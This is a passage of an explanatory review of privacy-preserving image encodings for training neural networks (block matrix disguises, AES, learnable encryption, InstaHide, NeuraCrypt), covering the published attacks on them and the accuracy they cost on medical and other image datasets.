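Some classifiers depend only on the distances between images. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, gives a new image the label of the most similar training images, so it would return the same answers on noise-free RMT images as on the originals. Deep networks don't work this way, and Sharma and Chen offer no theory of why these networks also succeed.

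A little algebra takes the argument further for one kind of network. Write all the pixels of an image as one long list x. A disguise without noise, including any shuffling, multiplies x by one large orthogonal matrix Q. If the first layer of a network connects to every pixel, it computes Wx, where W contains the layer's weights. A network that receives Qx could use the weights WQᵀ instead and compute

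$$(WQ^{\top})(Qx) = Wx$$

which is exactly what the original network computed. So some set of weights always gives the same answers on disguised images as on ordinary ones, although this doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Most image classifiers, including the ResNets in Sharma and Chen's experiments, are convolutional, and the algebra doesn't apply to them. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that has learned to detect a vertical edge can detect one anywhere. With a different secret matrix at each position, the same edge produces different numbers in different blocks, and a filter that overlaps two blocks receives a mixture of both. The network has to learn separate patterns for separate places, which is probably one reason disguised images are harder to learn from.

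### Encrypting a block with AES

RMT is linear, so regression on known pairs can reveal its matrices. AES, the cipher that protects much web traffic and stored data, is designed to keep its key secret even from someone who has many inputs and their encrypted outputs. Sharma and colleagues therefore rate AES as secure against a better-informed attacker than RMT can withstand, though they found that AES may reduce model quality more.

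AES takes 16 bytes and a key, and returns 16 bytes that look random. A 4 × 4 greyscale block with one byte per pixel fits exactly, while a larger block must be split into 16-byte pieces. DisguisedNets uses AES in electronic codebook (ECB) mode, which encrypts each piece separately, so equal pieces encrypted with the same key give equal outputs. Each block position has its own key, so two entirely black blocks match after encryption if they are at the same position in different images, but not if they are at different positions in one image.

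Cryptographers generally advise against ECB because it leaves these repeats visible. Safer modes add a value that changes with every message, so the same input gives unrelated outputs each time. But DisguisedNets needs the repeats, because if the owner encrypted training images with a safer mode, even two copies of the same photograph would have nothing in common, and a network would have nothing to learn from.

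AES preserves exact repeats of a block but no other similarity. For example, a block of sixteen pixels that all have the value 200 is at distance 1 from a block that is the same except for a single pixel of 201, and no person could tell them apart. In binary, they differ by one bit out of 128. AES is designed so that changing any one input bit flips about half of the output bits. The distance between the two encrypted blocks would typically be a little over 400, about the same as for two unrelated blocks, whereas RMT would keep it at 1.

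The kind of image therefore matters. Handwritten digits contain many completely black blocks, so a network can at least learn which positions are usually empty for each digit. In a photograph or a tissue slide, sixteen neighbouring pixels seldom repeat exactly from one image to the next, because light and texture vary slightly. In *Secure-by-Disguise*, classifiers of breast tissue did little better than random guessing on images encrypted with AES.

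### Learnable image encryption

Other researchers developed similar transformations, originally to let people share private photographs through social networks. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, Maung and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work, much of which comes from Hitoshi Kiya's group at Tokyo Metropolitan University. Social networks compress uploaded images again, which would ruin a file encrypted with AES. The encrypted file must therefore still be an image that JPEG compression can handle.

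The group's solution, called encryption-then-compression, cuts a photograph into blocks, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and uses secret keys to do four things:

1. Shuffle the blocks.
2. Rotate or flip each block.
3. Invert the brightness of about half the blocks, so that a pixel value p becomes 255 − p.
4. Swap the red, green and blue values within each block.

Such methods are collectively called perceptual encryption because they aim to hide what a person could see. In *A GAN-Based Image Transformation Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, Sirichotedumrong and Kiya contrast them with ciphers such as AES and RSA, whose output ordinary image software cannot use. Perceptual encryption that also lets a model learn from the images is called learnable image encryption.

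Disguising blocks this way is mathematically similar to RMT in many respects. Shuffling pixels is the same as multiplying the pixel list by a simple orthogonal matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Kiya and colleagues use this to prove that shuffling, rotating and flipping preserve distances between images. Inverting brightness also preserves them, because the difference between 255 − p and 255 − q is the same size as the difference between p and q.

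They then tested the result on 2,432 photographs of 38 people, using a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that can work from distances alone. The classifier performed as well on encrypted faces as on ordinary ones. Deep networks did not do as well on encrypted images, so researchers designed transformations specifically for these networks.

Masayuki Tanaka published the earliest of these, "learnable image encryption", in May 2018, five months before Sharma and Chen's poster. Tanaka's method splits every pixel value into two four-bit halves, shuffles the halves within a block and inverts some of them, using the same key for every block. An extra adaptation layer at the front of the network reduces the effect of the encryption. A later extension gives each block its own key and shuffles the blocks as well. Kiya's group also developed a pixel-based scheme that inverts and recolours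 each pixel separately, without blocks or an adaptation layer.

| Method | What changes inside a block | Same change in every block? | Are the blocks shuffled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisguisedNets with RMT | A matrix mixes the values in each column, with optional noise | No | Optional |
| DisguisedNets with AES | A cipher scrambles 16 bytes at a time | No | Optional |
| Encryption-then-compression | Rotation, flipping, inversion and colour swaps | No | Yes |
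| Tanaka | Half-pixels change places, and some are inverted | Yes | No |
| Extended Tanaka | The same operations as Tanaka | No | Yes |

RMT changes pixel values more thoroughly than the perceptual methods do. Inversion turns a pixel value of 10 into 245, and shuffling moves a value to another position, whereas RMT blends each value with its neighbours. However, the perceptual methods still produce a valid image that the owner can store and send as usual.

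### What the related methods reveal about learning

Results from learnable encryption help test the idea that networks learn from disguised images because the disguise preserves distances. *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using ConvMixer with Adaptative Permutation Matrix* (2023) compares several schemes on CIFAR-10. With the same main network, accuracy was 96.7% on ordinary images and 89.1% on encryption-then-compression images. Encryption-then-compression preserves distances, so preserving them is not enough to keep a deep network's full accuracy.

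Preserving the distances between images may not be necessary. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya trained a ResNet-18 on images from the pixel-based scheme, once with a single key for all images and once with a different key for each. Using different keys destroys the distances between images, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.3% to 91.1%. Accuracy probably held up because inverting a pixel doesn't change how far it is from mid-grey, so much of a picture's contrast survives whatever the key. RMT with a new matrix for each image would leave no such pattern in individual pixels.

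The comparison on CIFAR-10 also supports the point about convolutional filters. Tanaka's method, which treats every block alike, reached 94.5% accuracy, while the extended version reached 83.1% with the same block size and network. The extended version both shuffles the blocks and gives them separate keys, so the figures don't show how much of the drop comes from each change. DisguisedNets also uses a separate key for each position, which suggests that it loses some accuracy for the same reason.

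Changing the network to suit the disguise can also reduce the loss of accuracy. In 2018, *Towards Efficient and Secure Delivery of Data for Deep Learning with Privacy-Preserving* proposed Morphed Learning, in which a data provider sends out transformed data and developers use a specially built convolutional layer to train their networks on it without losing accuracy.

*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation Using Vision Transformer* applies the cancelling algebra directly. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same matrix E. After training, the owner replaces E with SE, where S is a secret matrix. If the owner then multiplies the pixels of each patch in a new image by the inverse of S, the two cancel and the network computes what it did before. Because the owner must first train the model on ordinary images, this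 protects the images that the model later analyses but not the training data. The method also relies on one secret matrix for all patches, because separate matrices like those in DisguisedNets would not cancel against a single E.

Learnable encryption is also used to protect models from unauthorized use. In *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access*, Maung (2022) trains classifiers on images transformed with a secret key, so that a stolen model is of little use without the key. The thesis follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

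Kiya and colleagues report the accuracy of models locked this way on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A model trained on images with half the pixels in each block inverted was right 93.4% of the time with the correct key, 12.5% with a wrong key and 12.2% on ordinary images. A model trained on images with the pixels in each block shuffled was right 92.6% of the time with the correct key, but a thief without the key would still get 27.8% of the answers right by using ordinary images.

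## Disguising by mixing images or by a secret network

RMT uses one key for a whole collection, and because it is linear, an attacker with enough known pairs can work out that key. Two later designs avoid this. InstaHide encodes each image with random choices that the owner never reuses. NeuraCrypt reuses its key but replaces the matrices with a secret random neural network, which is not linear. Both teams published challenges for attackers, and within months outside researchers had solved InstaHide's and the easier half of NeuraCrypt's.

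### Mixing images and flipping signs

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, had in mind owners such as hospitals that want to train a network together without showing one another their images. They first shift the pixel values of every image so that they average zero, which leaves some values positive and others negative. The owner then encodes a private image in four steps:

1. Choose k − 1 other images at random.
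2. Draw random weights that add up to one, and use them to blend the k images pixel by pixel.
3. Blend the labels with the same weights.
4. Go through the blended pixels and flip the sign of each one with a probability of one half.

In symbols, the encoded image is

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k)$$

where the λs are the weights, σ is a list of random signs, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For an example with k = 2, take two images of four pixels:

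$$x_1 = (0.6, -0.2, 0.4, -0.8), \qquad x_2 = (-0.4, 0.8, 0.2, -0.6)$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first pixel of the blend is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the whole blend is (0.20, 0.20, 0.32, −0.72). If the random signs are (−, +, −, −), the encoded image is (−0.20, 0.20, −0.32, 0.72). If the first image shows a cat and the second a truck, the new label is 60% cat and 40% truck.

Huang and colleagues recommend mixing k = 4, 5 or 6 images. In the version they consider safer, two of the images are private and the rest come from a large public collection such as ImageNet, whose labels the method ignores. The owner encodes each private image again in every pass of training, with new partner images, weights and signs, so 50 passes produce 50 different encodings of each one.

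Networks can learn from such images partly because blending helps them. Researchers already blended training images to make ordinary classifiers more accurate, a technique called Mixup. On small colour photographs, Huang and colleagues got better accuracy from flipping the signs of blended pairs than from flipping the signs of single images. Larger values of k cost some accuracy, as their results show:

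| Test images | Ordinary training | k = 4, private images only | k = 4, with public images | k = 6, with public images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| ImageNet | 77.4% | 72.6% | not tested | not tested |

For these figures, the owner also encoded each test image, typically ten times, and averaged the model's answers. This step made almost no difference with small photographs. On CIFAR-10, the k = 4 model that used only private images was 91.2% accurate on unencoded test images. On ImageNet, skipping the step reduced accuracy to 1.4%.

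Anyone can encode a test image without a secret, though, because the random choices are new each time. InstaHide is therefore meant to protect the training images, and it does not restrict who can use the model as a keyed disguise does. An outsider trying to infer the domain of a CIFAR-10 model could send it ordinary pictures.

### Why its designers thought InstaHide was hard to break

Huang and colleagues argued that an attacker with one encoded image would have to find out which public images had gone into it. With about ten million public images and k = 4, there are roughly 10¹⁴ combinations to try. Guessing the signs instead would take far more tries, since a 32 × 32 photograph in three colours has 3,072 of them. They did not claim that the encoding was as strong as a standard cipher.

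An attacker with many encodings can also try to find those that contain the same private image and average them to blur away the other images. Huang and colleagues had shown that this works against plain Mixup. They conjectured that the sign flips would prevent it, because the encodings of different images looked statistically alike. When they gave a simulated attacker the correct groups, it recovered vague outlines of some pictures, but it failed when it had to find the groups itself.

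They then released a challenge made up of 5,000 encoded images, produced from 100 private ones with k = 6.

### How the attack on InstaHide works

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge with less than an hour of computing. They began by replacing every pixel with its absolute value. In the example above, this turns the encoded image into (0.20, 0.20, 0.32, 0.72), whichever signs the owner drew. This loses the sign of the blend, but it also removes all the randomness the flips added. Huang and colleagues had themselves noted that flipping signs at random amounts to publishing only the absolute values.

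Carlini and colleagues next grouped the encodings by private image. They made their own InstaHide encodings from public photographs and trained a network on them to predict whether two encodings shared a private image. The network was right 91% of the time. They used its scores to form 100 provisional groups, one for each private image. A second network then compared each encoding with four members of a group at once, which raised the accuracy to 96%. Since every encoding contains exactly two private images, an optimisation routine could assign each encoding to its two most likely groups.

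That left the pictures themselves. The published labels gave away the weights: a label of 0.3 cat and 0.2 truck means that the cat picture had a weight of 0.3 and the truck picture 0.2. Suppose an encoding contains private images 3 and 8 with these weights. For any one pixel position, the attacker knows that

$$|\,0.3\,a_3 + 0.2\,a_8 + \text{public part}\,| = \text{published absolute value}$$

where a₃ and a₈ are the unknown pixels of the two private images. The challenge supplies 5,000 such equations for each position, with only 100 private pixels to find. Carlini and colleagues treated the public part as random noise and searched for the private pixels that left the least noise unexplained. They recovered all 100 images, with some errors in colour and fine detail but easily recognisable. The same program worked without changes on encodings that they had made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

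In their reply, Huang and colleagues accept that the reconstructions are faithful but dispute how widely the attack applies. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, so a large collection would be much harder to attack than the one in the challenge. The attack also needs the encoded images, but they say InstaHide is more typically used in federated learning, where each owner trains on its own computers and shares only model updates. An attacker would first have to reconstruct the encoded images from those updates.

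The second point does not help an owner who sends encoded images to a cloud provider, because the provider has all of them. It also retreats from the original argument, in which Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker saw every encoding and conjectured that the images would still be safe.

They also reply that the attack cannot work on a single encoding. Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack that can, if the attacker knows the full set of public images. The attacker uses a GAN to estimate the missing signs, then finds the public images that best match the blend and subtracts them. In a test with k = 4 and 9,900 public images, this identified all three public images in 69% of the encodings. A real owner could choose from millions of public images and crop them at random, which would make the search harder. Carlini and colleagues say that raising k would not stop the main attack,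 because a blend of more public images behaves more like the random noise that their method assumes.

### What no encoding can promise

Carlini and colleagues also asked whether a better design could succeed where InstaHide had failed. They define privacy through a guessing game, as cryptographers do. The attacker chooses a labelling rule and two training sets that differ in one image, which has the same label in both. The owner picks one of the sets by coin toss, encodes it and publishes the result. The attacker then guesses which set it was. The encoding is private if no attacker with feasible computing power can guess noticeably better than chance.

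Their first theorem concerns tasks with two classes. If training on the encoded images produces models that are at least 51% accurate on ordinary images, some attacker can beat chance by roughly 1/(3n), where n is the number of training images. The proof has three steps:

1. Take one training set labelled by some rule and another labelled by the opposite rule. A model trained on an encoding of the first set learns the rule, and a model trained on an encoding of the second learns its opposite. An attacker can therefore train a model on the encoded set, test it on a large number of new images and tell almost certainly which set the owner encoded.
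2. Change the first set into the second one image at a time, in three stages of n steps. The stages are arranged so that the sets before and after any single step both obey a common rule.
3. An attacker can tell the two ends of this chain apart almost perfectly, so at least one of the 3n steps must make a detectable difference of about 1/(3n).

For a collection of 10,000 images, this attacker would guess right about 50.003% of the time. A cryptographer would reject a cipher that let an attacker do even this much better than chance, but an advantage this small would not reveal anyone's face.

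A second theorem shows that the attacker has a much larger advantage when the same encoding supports many unrelated tasks. The attacker trains a classifier for each task and applies the classifiers to an encoded image to predict, for example, whether the person wears glasses or has a beard. With enough predictions, the attacker can tell which of two known pictures the encoding came from. A third theorem shows that if the encoding supports only one task, either an attacker can tell encodings apart or anyone with the encoder can extract an almost perfect classifier from it. In the second case, the encoder would have to contain most of what the owner hoped to learn by training.

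These theorems cover only encoders without a secret key, so they do not rule out every image disguise. The first also requires a model that works on ordinary images, which a disguised model is designed not to do. Carlini and colleagues say their results leave open whether an encoding can prevent an attacker from reconstructing images, which is the more modest aim of a block disguise. In a later paper on NeuraCrypt, several of the same researchers say the distinguishing attacks extend to keyed encoders if the attacker can get other images of their choice encoded. The owner of a keyed disguise therefore has a theoretical reason, besides the practical risk of regression, to prevent others from using the encoder.

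### A secret random network

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, wanted to let a hospital publish its X-rays in encoded form, so that anyone could build diagnostic models from them. The hospital fills a neural network with random weights, never trains it and keeps the weights secret. It encodes an X-ray of 256 × 256 pixels as follows:

1. Cut the image into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
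2. Pass each patch through several layers, each of which multiplies the values by a random matrix and sets negative results to zero.
3. Add a secret list of random numbers that depends on the patch's position, and apply a last layer.
4. Shuffle the patches, in a new random order for every image.

For the patch at position i, the last two layers compute

$$y_i = A \, \max(0,\; g(x_i) + \delta_i) + b$$

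where g stands for the earlier layers, δ_i is the secret list for that position, and A and b are random weights. The hospital publishes the shuffled patches, each now a list of 2,048 numbers, together with the true diagnosis. The key consists of about 23 million weights.

If NeuraCrypt did not set negative values to zero, all its layers would collapse into a single matrix, and it would be a linear disguise much like RMT.

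Yala and colleagues tested it on two public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with five diagnoses. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability, in percent, that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 50, and a perfect model has an AUC of 100.

| Training X-rays | AUC, ordinary images | AUC, NeuraCrypt |
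|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 80 | 80 |
| CheXpert | 77 | 79 |
| Both collections, one secret network | 82 | 83 |
| Both collections, a different secret network for each | not applicable | 82 |

The encoding caused no measurable loss in performance, and two hospitals could combine their data without sharing a key. However, the comparison model was a small vision transformer of the same design as the one trained on the encodings, so the table does not show how NeuraCrypt compares with the best available X-ray classifier.

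The privacy argument for NeuraCrypt starts from an ideal encoder that replaces each image with a random other image with the same label. Someone who saw the result would learn only the labels. Building this encoder requires knowing every possible image and its label, so Yala and colleagues proposed random networks as an approximation. They said that the ideal encoder's guarantee does not carry over to NeuraCrypt and that its privacy could be tested only by attacking it.

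Their own main attack trained a copy of the secret network until its encodings of known X-rays were statistically similar to the published ones. Against a linear encoder, the copy's error was 0.43 times that of a trivial guess, so the attack partly succeeded. Against NeuraCrypt, the error was 4.44 times the trivial guess's with seven layers and 7.97 times with two. Because the attack did worse against the simpler network, the high errors probably reflect the difficulty of training the copy more than the strength of the encoder.

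### Which half of the NeuraCrypt challenge fell

Yala and colleagues released a two-part challenge. In Challenge 1, the attacker receives a set of original X-rays and their encoded versions in a different order, and has to match them. In Challenge 2, which represents the intended use, the attacker has only the encoded images and other X-rays from the same kind of source, and has to work out the secret network.

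Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved Challenge 1 completely. They matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine, by building up a weak clue in stages:

1. They encoded patches with random networks of their own and trained a model to judge whether a patch and an encoded patch belonged together. It was right up to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
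2. Combining the judgements for all the patches in an image gave a test that was right more than 95% of the time for a pair of images. This was still too weak. Even a test that is wrong only 1% of the time would wrongly accept about 100 of 10,000 candidates. At this stage about 2% of the matches were correct.
3. The secret lists δ_i gave away the shuffling. Encoded patches from the same position have the same δ_i and so resemble one another slightly, which let the attackers put the patches of all the images in a common order.
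4. With the patches in order, they repeated the comparison. About half of the matches were now correct, and further rounds corrected the rest.

They then used the matches to copy the secret network, by training a new network to turn the originals into their encodings. Each pair supplies about half a million numbers, so in principle about 60 correct pairs are enough to determine the roughly 30 million weights of the version they attacked. Anyone with that copy can also attack X-rays that the hospital later encodes with the same key.

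Challenge 2 remained unsolved in August 2021. Carlini and colleagues did not attempt it, and they wrote that their attack needs some known original images as well as the encoded ones.

The two teams disagreed about which challenge matters. In a statement published with the attack, the NeuraCrypt team said that someone who already has all the original X-rays has no reason to attack the encoded ones. They blamed the break on the step that sets negative values to zero and described Challenge 1 as a simplified stepping stone. They accepted that a real attacker might obtain a few originals, but thought that case was closer to Challenge 2.

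Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers have long required a cipher to stay secure against an attacker who knows some of the original messages. A patient can get an original image by having a scan and asking for a copy. They also described an encoder that publishes the raw image with a string of secret random values attached. Under their reading of Challenge 2's scoring rules, an attacker who tried to imitate this encoder would fail because the random values could not be guessed, even though the raw images would be visible. The NeuraCrypt team objected that the challenge's rules also count recovering the raw images as a solution.

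For an owner, the deciding question in this dispute is whether an attacker could obtain original images. A patient who has only their own scan has far fewer than 60 pairs, and would still have to find which encoding belongs to it. A hospital that had contributed some of the same X-rays to a public collection would be much more exposed. Matching X-rays to their encodings would also reveal diagnoses, since the hospital publishes each encoding with its label. NeuraCrypt is therefore vulnerable, like RMT, to attackers who have original images, while attackers broke InstaHide's challenge without any.

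### What the successors changed

*Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022) is designed to prevent attackers from matching encoded images to their originals. It alternates random layers, which serve as the key, with layers trained on public X-rays to make a network that does this matching fail. It also secretly permutes the labels, so that with two classes an outsider can't tell which one means "ill".

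They measured privacy by guesswork, the number of guesses an attacker needs to find one correct match. With 10,000 originals and 10,000 encodings, random guessing takes about 10,000 attempts. The attackers they trained needed between about 8,400 and 10,100 on average, depending on the network design. Against their simplified version of InstaHide, an attacker's first guess was right.

This protection reduced accuracy, with average AUC over four diagnoses falling from 86 for the best model trained on ordinary X-rays to 78. A version of Syfer with random instead of trained extra layers reached 84, but an attacker needed fewer than two guesses to find a match. Hiding the labels was also essential. When Yala and colleagues published the true diagnoses with the encodings, guesswork fell to between 36 and 80. Even with hidden labels, guesswork averaged only about 1,700 for one diagnosis and was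 sometimes below 100.

Syfer's designers trained all of these attackers themselves and warn that more powerful ones may succeed. In their tests, they also assumed that the attacker couldn't submit images to the hospital's encoder.

*PEOPL* (Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues, 2023) keeps NeuraCrypt's image encoder design and X-ray results, and adds a text encoder and a new theory of privacy. Its privacy score is the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the secret encoder, measured in bits. If an attacker can't decide between two equally likely encoders, the score is 1 bit. The paper proves that applying one random encoder after another never lowers the score, which supports using many layers.

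They also found that someone who has both the originals and the encodings can in effect identify the encoder. PEOPL therefore requires that none of the private images appear in a public dataset, and an owner must remove any that do before encoding. This requirement excludes the setting of Challenge 1 by assumption, and the published matching attack should still work wherever the assumption fails. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues advise against using the method for sensitive data yet.

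*Color-NeuraCrypt* (2023) extends the secret network to colour photographs and reports better accuracy on them than the original NeuraCrypt. It also reports that an existing algorithm can still match plain images to encrypted ones. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) looks for mathematical limits on how well an attacker can invert an encoding. InstaHide and NeuraCrypt came with no such limits.

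### What a public challenge can show

PEOPL's theory helps explain why designers' own tests are weak evidence. The privacy score depends on the best possible attack, which nobody can carry out on a real network. Any attack a designer runs gives only an upper limit on the score. An attack may fail because the encoder is strong or because the attack is poor.

InstaHide is an example of a defense that was first tested with a poor attack. Huang and colleagues, who proposed it, tried to group encodings by restoring the signs with a GAN and then applying a standard measure of image similarity. The GAN corrected only half of the flipped signs, and the grouping failed. Carlini and colleagues succeeded by training a network directly on absolute values, without restoring the signs. They had no stake in InstaHide's success and had experience breaking other methods.

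A challenge can also keep the answers secret, which makes it harder to tune an attack to one dataset. Carlini and colleagues developed their NeuraCrypt attack entirely on ImageNet photographs before running it on the hospital X-rays. Its perfect score on the X-rays is strong evidence that the weakness lies in the encoder and not in one collection of images.

A challenge also tests the actual software, so it can reveal flaws that an analysis of the method on paper would miss. InstaHide's code drew its random signs from a generator that was not designed for security and had only about four billion possible starting points. Carlini and colleagues tried them all in 120 hours of processor time, found the one used for the challenge and recovered every random choice the program had made. A better generator would fix this flaw.

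An unsolved challenge is much weaker evidence about a scheme's security than a solved one. Few people may have seriously tried to solve it, and its rules may exclude something a real attacker would have, such as a few original scans. A hospital also can't withdraw encoded X-rays once others have copied them, so an attack discovered ten years later would still expose the patients.

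## Choosing settings and measuring the accuracy lost

An owner who disguises images block by block must choose the block size, the noise level, whether to shuffle the blocks, and which network to train. All four choices can affect the model's accuracy. No theory yet predicts by how much, so owners have to rely on experiments.

### Early results on small images

Sharma and Chen published accuracy figures for RMT in 2019. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet's accuracy was 93.4% with ordinary images and 89.3% with images disguised using 2 × 2 blocks and noise of up to 25. On LFW faces, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 90.6% with the same block size and noise of up to 50. On MNIST digits, a simpler network reached 96.6% with images disguised using shuffled 7 × 7 blocks and noise of up to 100.

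With a loss of four percentage points, the CIFAR-10 model made about 60% more mistakes, or 10.7 per 100 images instead of 6.6. The LFW result is less certain because the test set had only 150 photographs, so the whole difference amounts to five or six of them.

Gu and Chen later measured an accuracy drop of around 5% for ResNet-18 on small greyscale images. They found this drop both for RMT, with four blocks per image and no noise, and for InstaHide, with two images per blend. They suggested that more sophisticated networks might close the gap.

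### The 2026 medical evaluation

Most of these test images were only about 30 pixels wide. In July 2026, Rojas, He and colleagues published *Secure-by-Disguise*, which tests RMT, AES and NeuraCrypt on four public medical datasets, with every image resized to 256 × 256 pixels:

| Images | Number | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue slides | 1,820 | Choose between two classes |
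| Wound photographs | 738 | Choose among six classes |
| Colonoscopy images (CVC-ClinicDB) | 612 | Mark the pixels that show a polyp |
| Diabetic foot wounds (Wound Patch) | 110 | Mark the pixels that show the wound |

Marking pixels in this way is called segmentation. For RMT and AES, Rojas and colleagues trained four convolutional networks to classify images (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet34 and ResNet50) and two to segment them (U-Net and UNet++). All six started from weights trained on ImageNet. NeuraCrypt needs a vision transformer, so they tested it with one.

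The researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided each dataset into five parts, trained on three, used one to monitor training and tested on the last, then repeated this until every part had been the test set. They used the same divisions for every method. For the foot wounds, this left only 66 photographs for training and 22 for testing each time.

They scored the classifiers by F1, which for one class is

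$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the images that the network correctly assigns to the class, FP the images it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the images of that class it misses. If a network finds 90 of 100 cancers and raises 20 false alarms, its F1 for cancer is 180/210, or about 0.86. The macro F1 that Rojas and colleagues report is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

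On ordinary breast tissue slides, the four convolutional networks had F1 scores between 0.921 and 0.965. RMT lowered these by about 10%, to roughly 0.83 to 0.87, with a similar loss for each network. With AES, the scores fell close to the 0.5 or so expected from random guessing. If the two classes are equally common, a drop in F1 from 0.95 to 0.85 means about 15 mistakes per 100 slides instead of 5.

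RMT also preserved the most accuracy of the three disguises on the six-class wound photographs. AES reduced accuracy less there than on the breast tissue images, and NeuraCrypt ranked between RMT and AES on both datasets.

NeuraCrypt's results need a separate baseline because its vision transformer was less accurate than the convolutional networks even without disguised images. On ordinary breast tissue slides, the transformer scored 0.844, about the same as the convolutional networks scored on slides disguised with RMT. An owner who chose NeuraCrypt for this task would therefore lose about as much accuracy by switching to the transformer as by using RMT, and would lose more when the images were disguised.

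### Segmentation loses much more

For segmentation, Rojas and colleagues used the Dice score, which applies the F1 formula to pixels instead of images. If a polyp covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 1,000 pixels, of which 480 are on the polyp, the Dice score is 0.48. U-Net and UNet++ gave nearly identical results:

| Images | Ordinary | RMT | AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | about 0.92 | about 0.48 | 0.24–0.25 |
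| Foot wounds | about 0.87 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62–0.63 |

In two examples, the RMT model's output would not help a doctor who needed an outline of the polyp or wound. In the colonoscopy example, the model marked only a small patch inside the polyp, and in the wound example, it marked the whole wound but also much of the skin around it.

Some of RMT's 0.68 on the foot wounds may come from the usual size and position of the wounds, which is a reason to doubt that this score is as much better than the polyp score as it looks. AES destroys almost all similarity between images, yet the AES models still scored over 0.6. A model can reach such a score without detecting the wound. For example, if wounds filled 45% of every photograph, marking the entire photograph would give a Dice score of 0.62.

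NeuraCrypt barely changed the vision transformer's Dice scores on either dataset. This is only weak evidence that NeuraCrypt preserves accuracy, because the transformer already did far worse than U-Net on ordinary images and had much less accuracy to lose.

Rojas and colleagues think segmentation loses more accuracy than classification because it depends on exact local detail, which block transformations disturb, while a classifier can rely on the general character of an image. A segmentation network has to label every pixel, including those in blocks it interprets poorly, whereas a classifier can still use the other blocks.

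Without noise, RMT preserves all of this detail, because anyone with the matrices can reverse it exactly. Training is difficult because the model must learn separate patterns for each block position. With 8 × 8 blocks, a 256 × 256 image has 1,024 positions, and the colonoscopy dataset provides only about 370 training images.

Research on street scenes suggests that matching the network more closely to the disguise can avoid most of this loss. In *A Privacy-Preserving Semantic-Segmentation Method Using Domain-Adaptation Technique*, Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2025) shuffled the pixels within each block of the images in Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the number of correctly marked pixels divided by the number in the marked area, the true area or both. IoU is stricter than Dice, and a Dice score of 0.48 corresponds to an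 IoU of 0.32.

Their best vision transformer had an average IoU of 73.3% on ordinary images and 53.6% on shuffled ones. When they applied the same shuffle to the transformer's first layer before training, the average was 72.6%.

This near-complete recovery depends on a weaker disguise than RMT, one that shuffles every block the same way and leaves it in place. Sueyoshi and colleagues leave tests against attacks to future work. The owner sends the cloud provider a pretrained model with a shuffled first layer. If the original model is public, as in these experiments, the provider could try the obvious attack of comparing the two versions of that layer to work out the shuffle.

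### Block size, noise and shuffling

Small blocks usually give better accuracy. Sharma and Chen found this for CIFAR-10 and LFW, while block size made little difference for MNIST. A likely reason is that small blocks mix only nearby pixels, so more of the picture's coarse layout survives.

In the medical evaluation, classifiers also did best with 2 × 2 blocks, but other sizes lowered F1 by only about 0.01 to 0.02. Rojas and colleagues expected 2 × 2 blocks to be the easiest for an attacker with known pairs to undo. An owner classifying medical images can therefore use larger blocks with little loss in F1. For segmentation, blocks of about 8 × 8 worked best, and very small or very large blocks lowered the Dice score.

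In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management*, Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya (2026) found that accuracy fell more steeply on street scenes. They shuffled pixels within small blocks, using a new key for every image. Average IoU was 61.6% on ordinary images, 56.1% with 4 × 4 blocks, 50.0% with 8 × 8 and 44.5% with 16 × 16. They say that even 4 × 4 blocks could hide car number plates, though larger blocks hid the scene better.

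Their results also show that the choice of measure can conceal a loss. With 16 × 16 blocks, the share of all pixels labelled correctly fell only from 92.9% to 88.4%. Large areas dominate that figure, so a network can score well while missing small objects. An owner who needs to find small polyps should judge the disguise by IoU or Dice.

The evidence on whether noise reduces accuracy is mixed. Sharma and Chen found that more noise clearly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and LFW but not on MNIST. In the medical evaluation, most noise levels changed F1 and Dice by no more than 0.02. Classification got noticeably worse only at the highest level, 256, which is as wide as the whole range of grey levels, and segmentation hardly changed even then. The larger size of the medical images may explain the difference, since a network can average out noise over more pixels. Owners of small photographs should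 start without noise, while owners of large images can probably add a moderate amount with little loss of accuracy.

Shuffling the blocks had a negligible effect on accuracy for MNIST and a moderate one for LFW, but Sharma and Chen called the loss on CIFAR-10 "a bit alarming." *Domain Adaptation for Efficiently Fine-tuning Vision Transformer with Encrypted Images* (2023) reports a similar problem with vision transformers, whose accuracy fell most when the disguise shuffled both the pixels within blocks and the blocks themselves.

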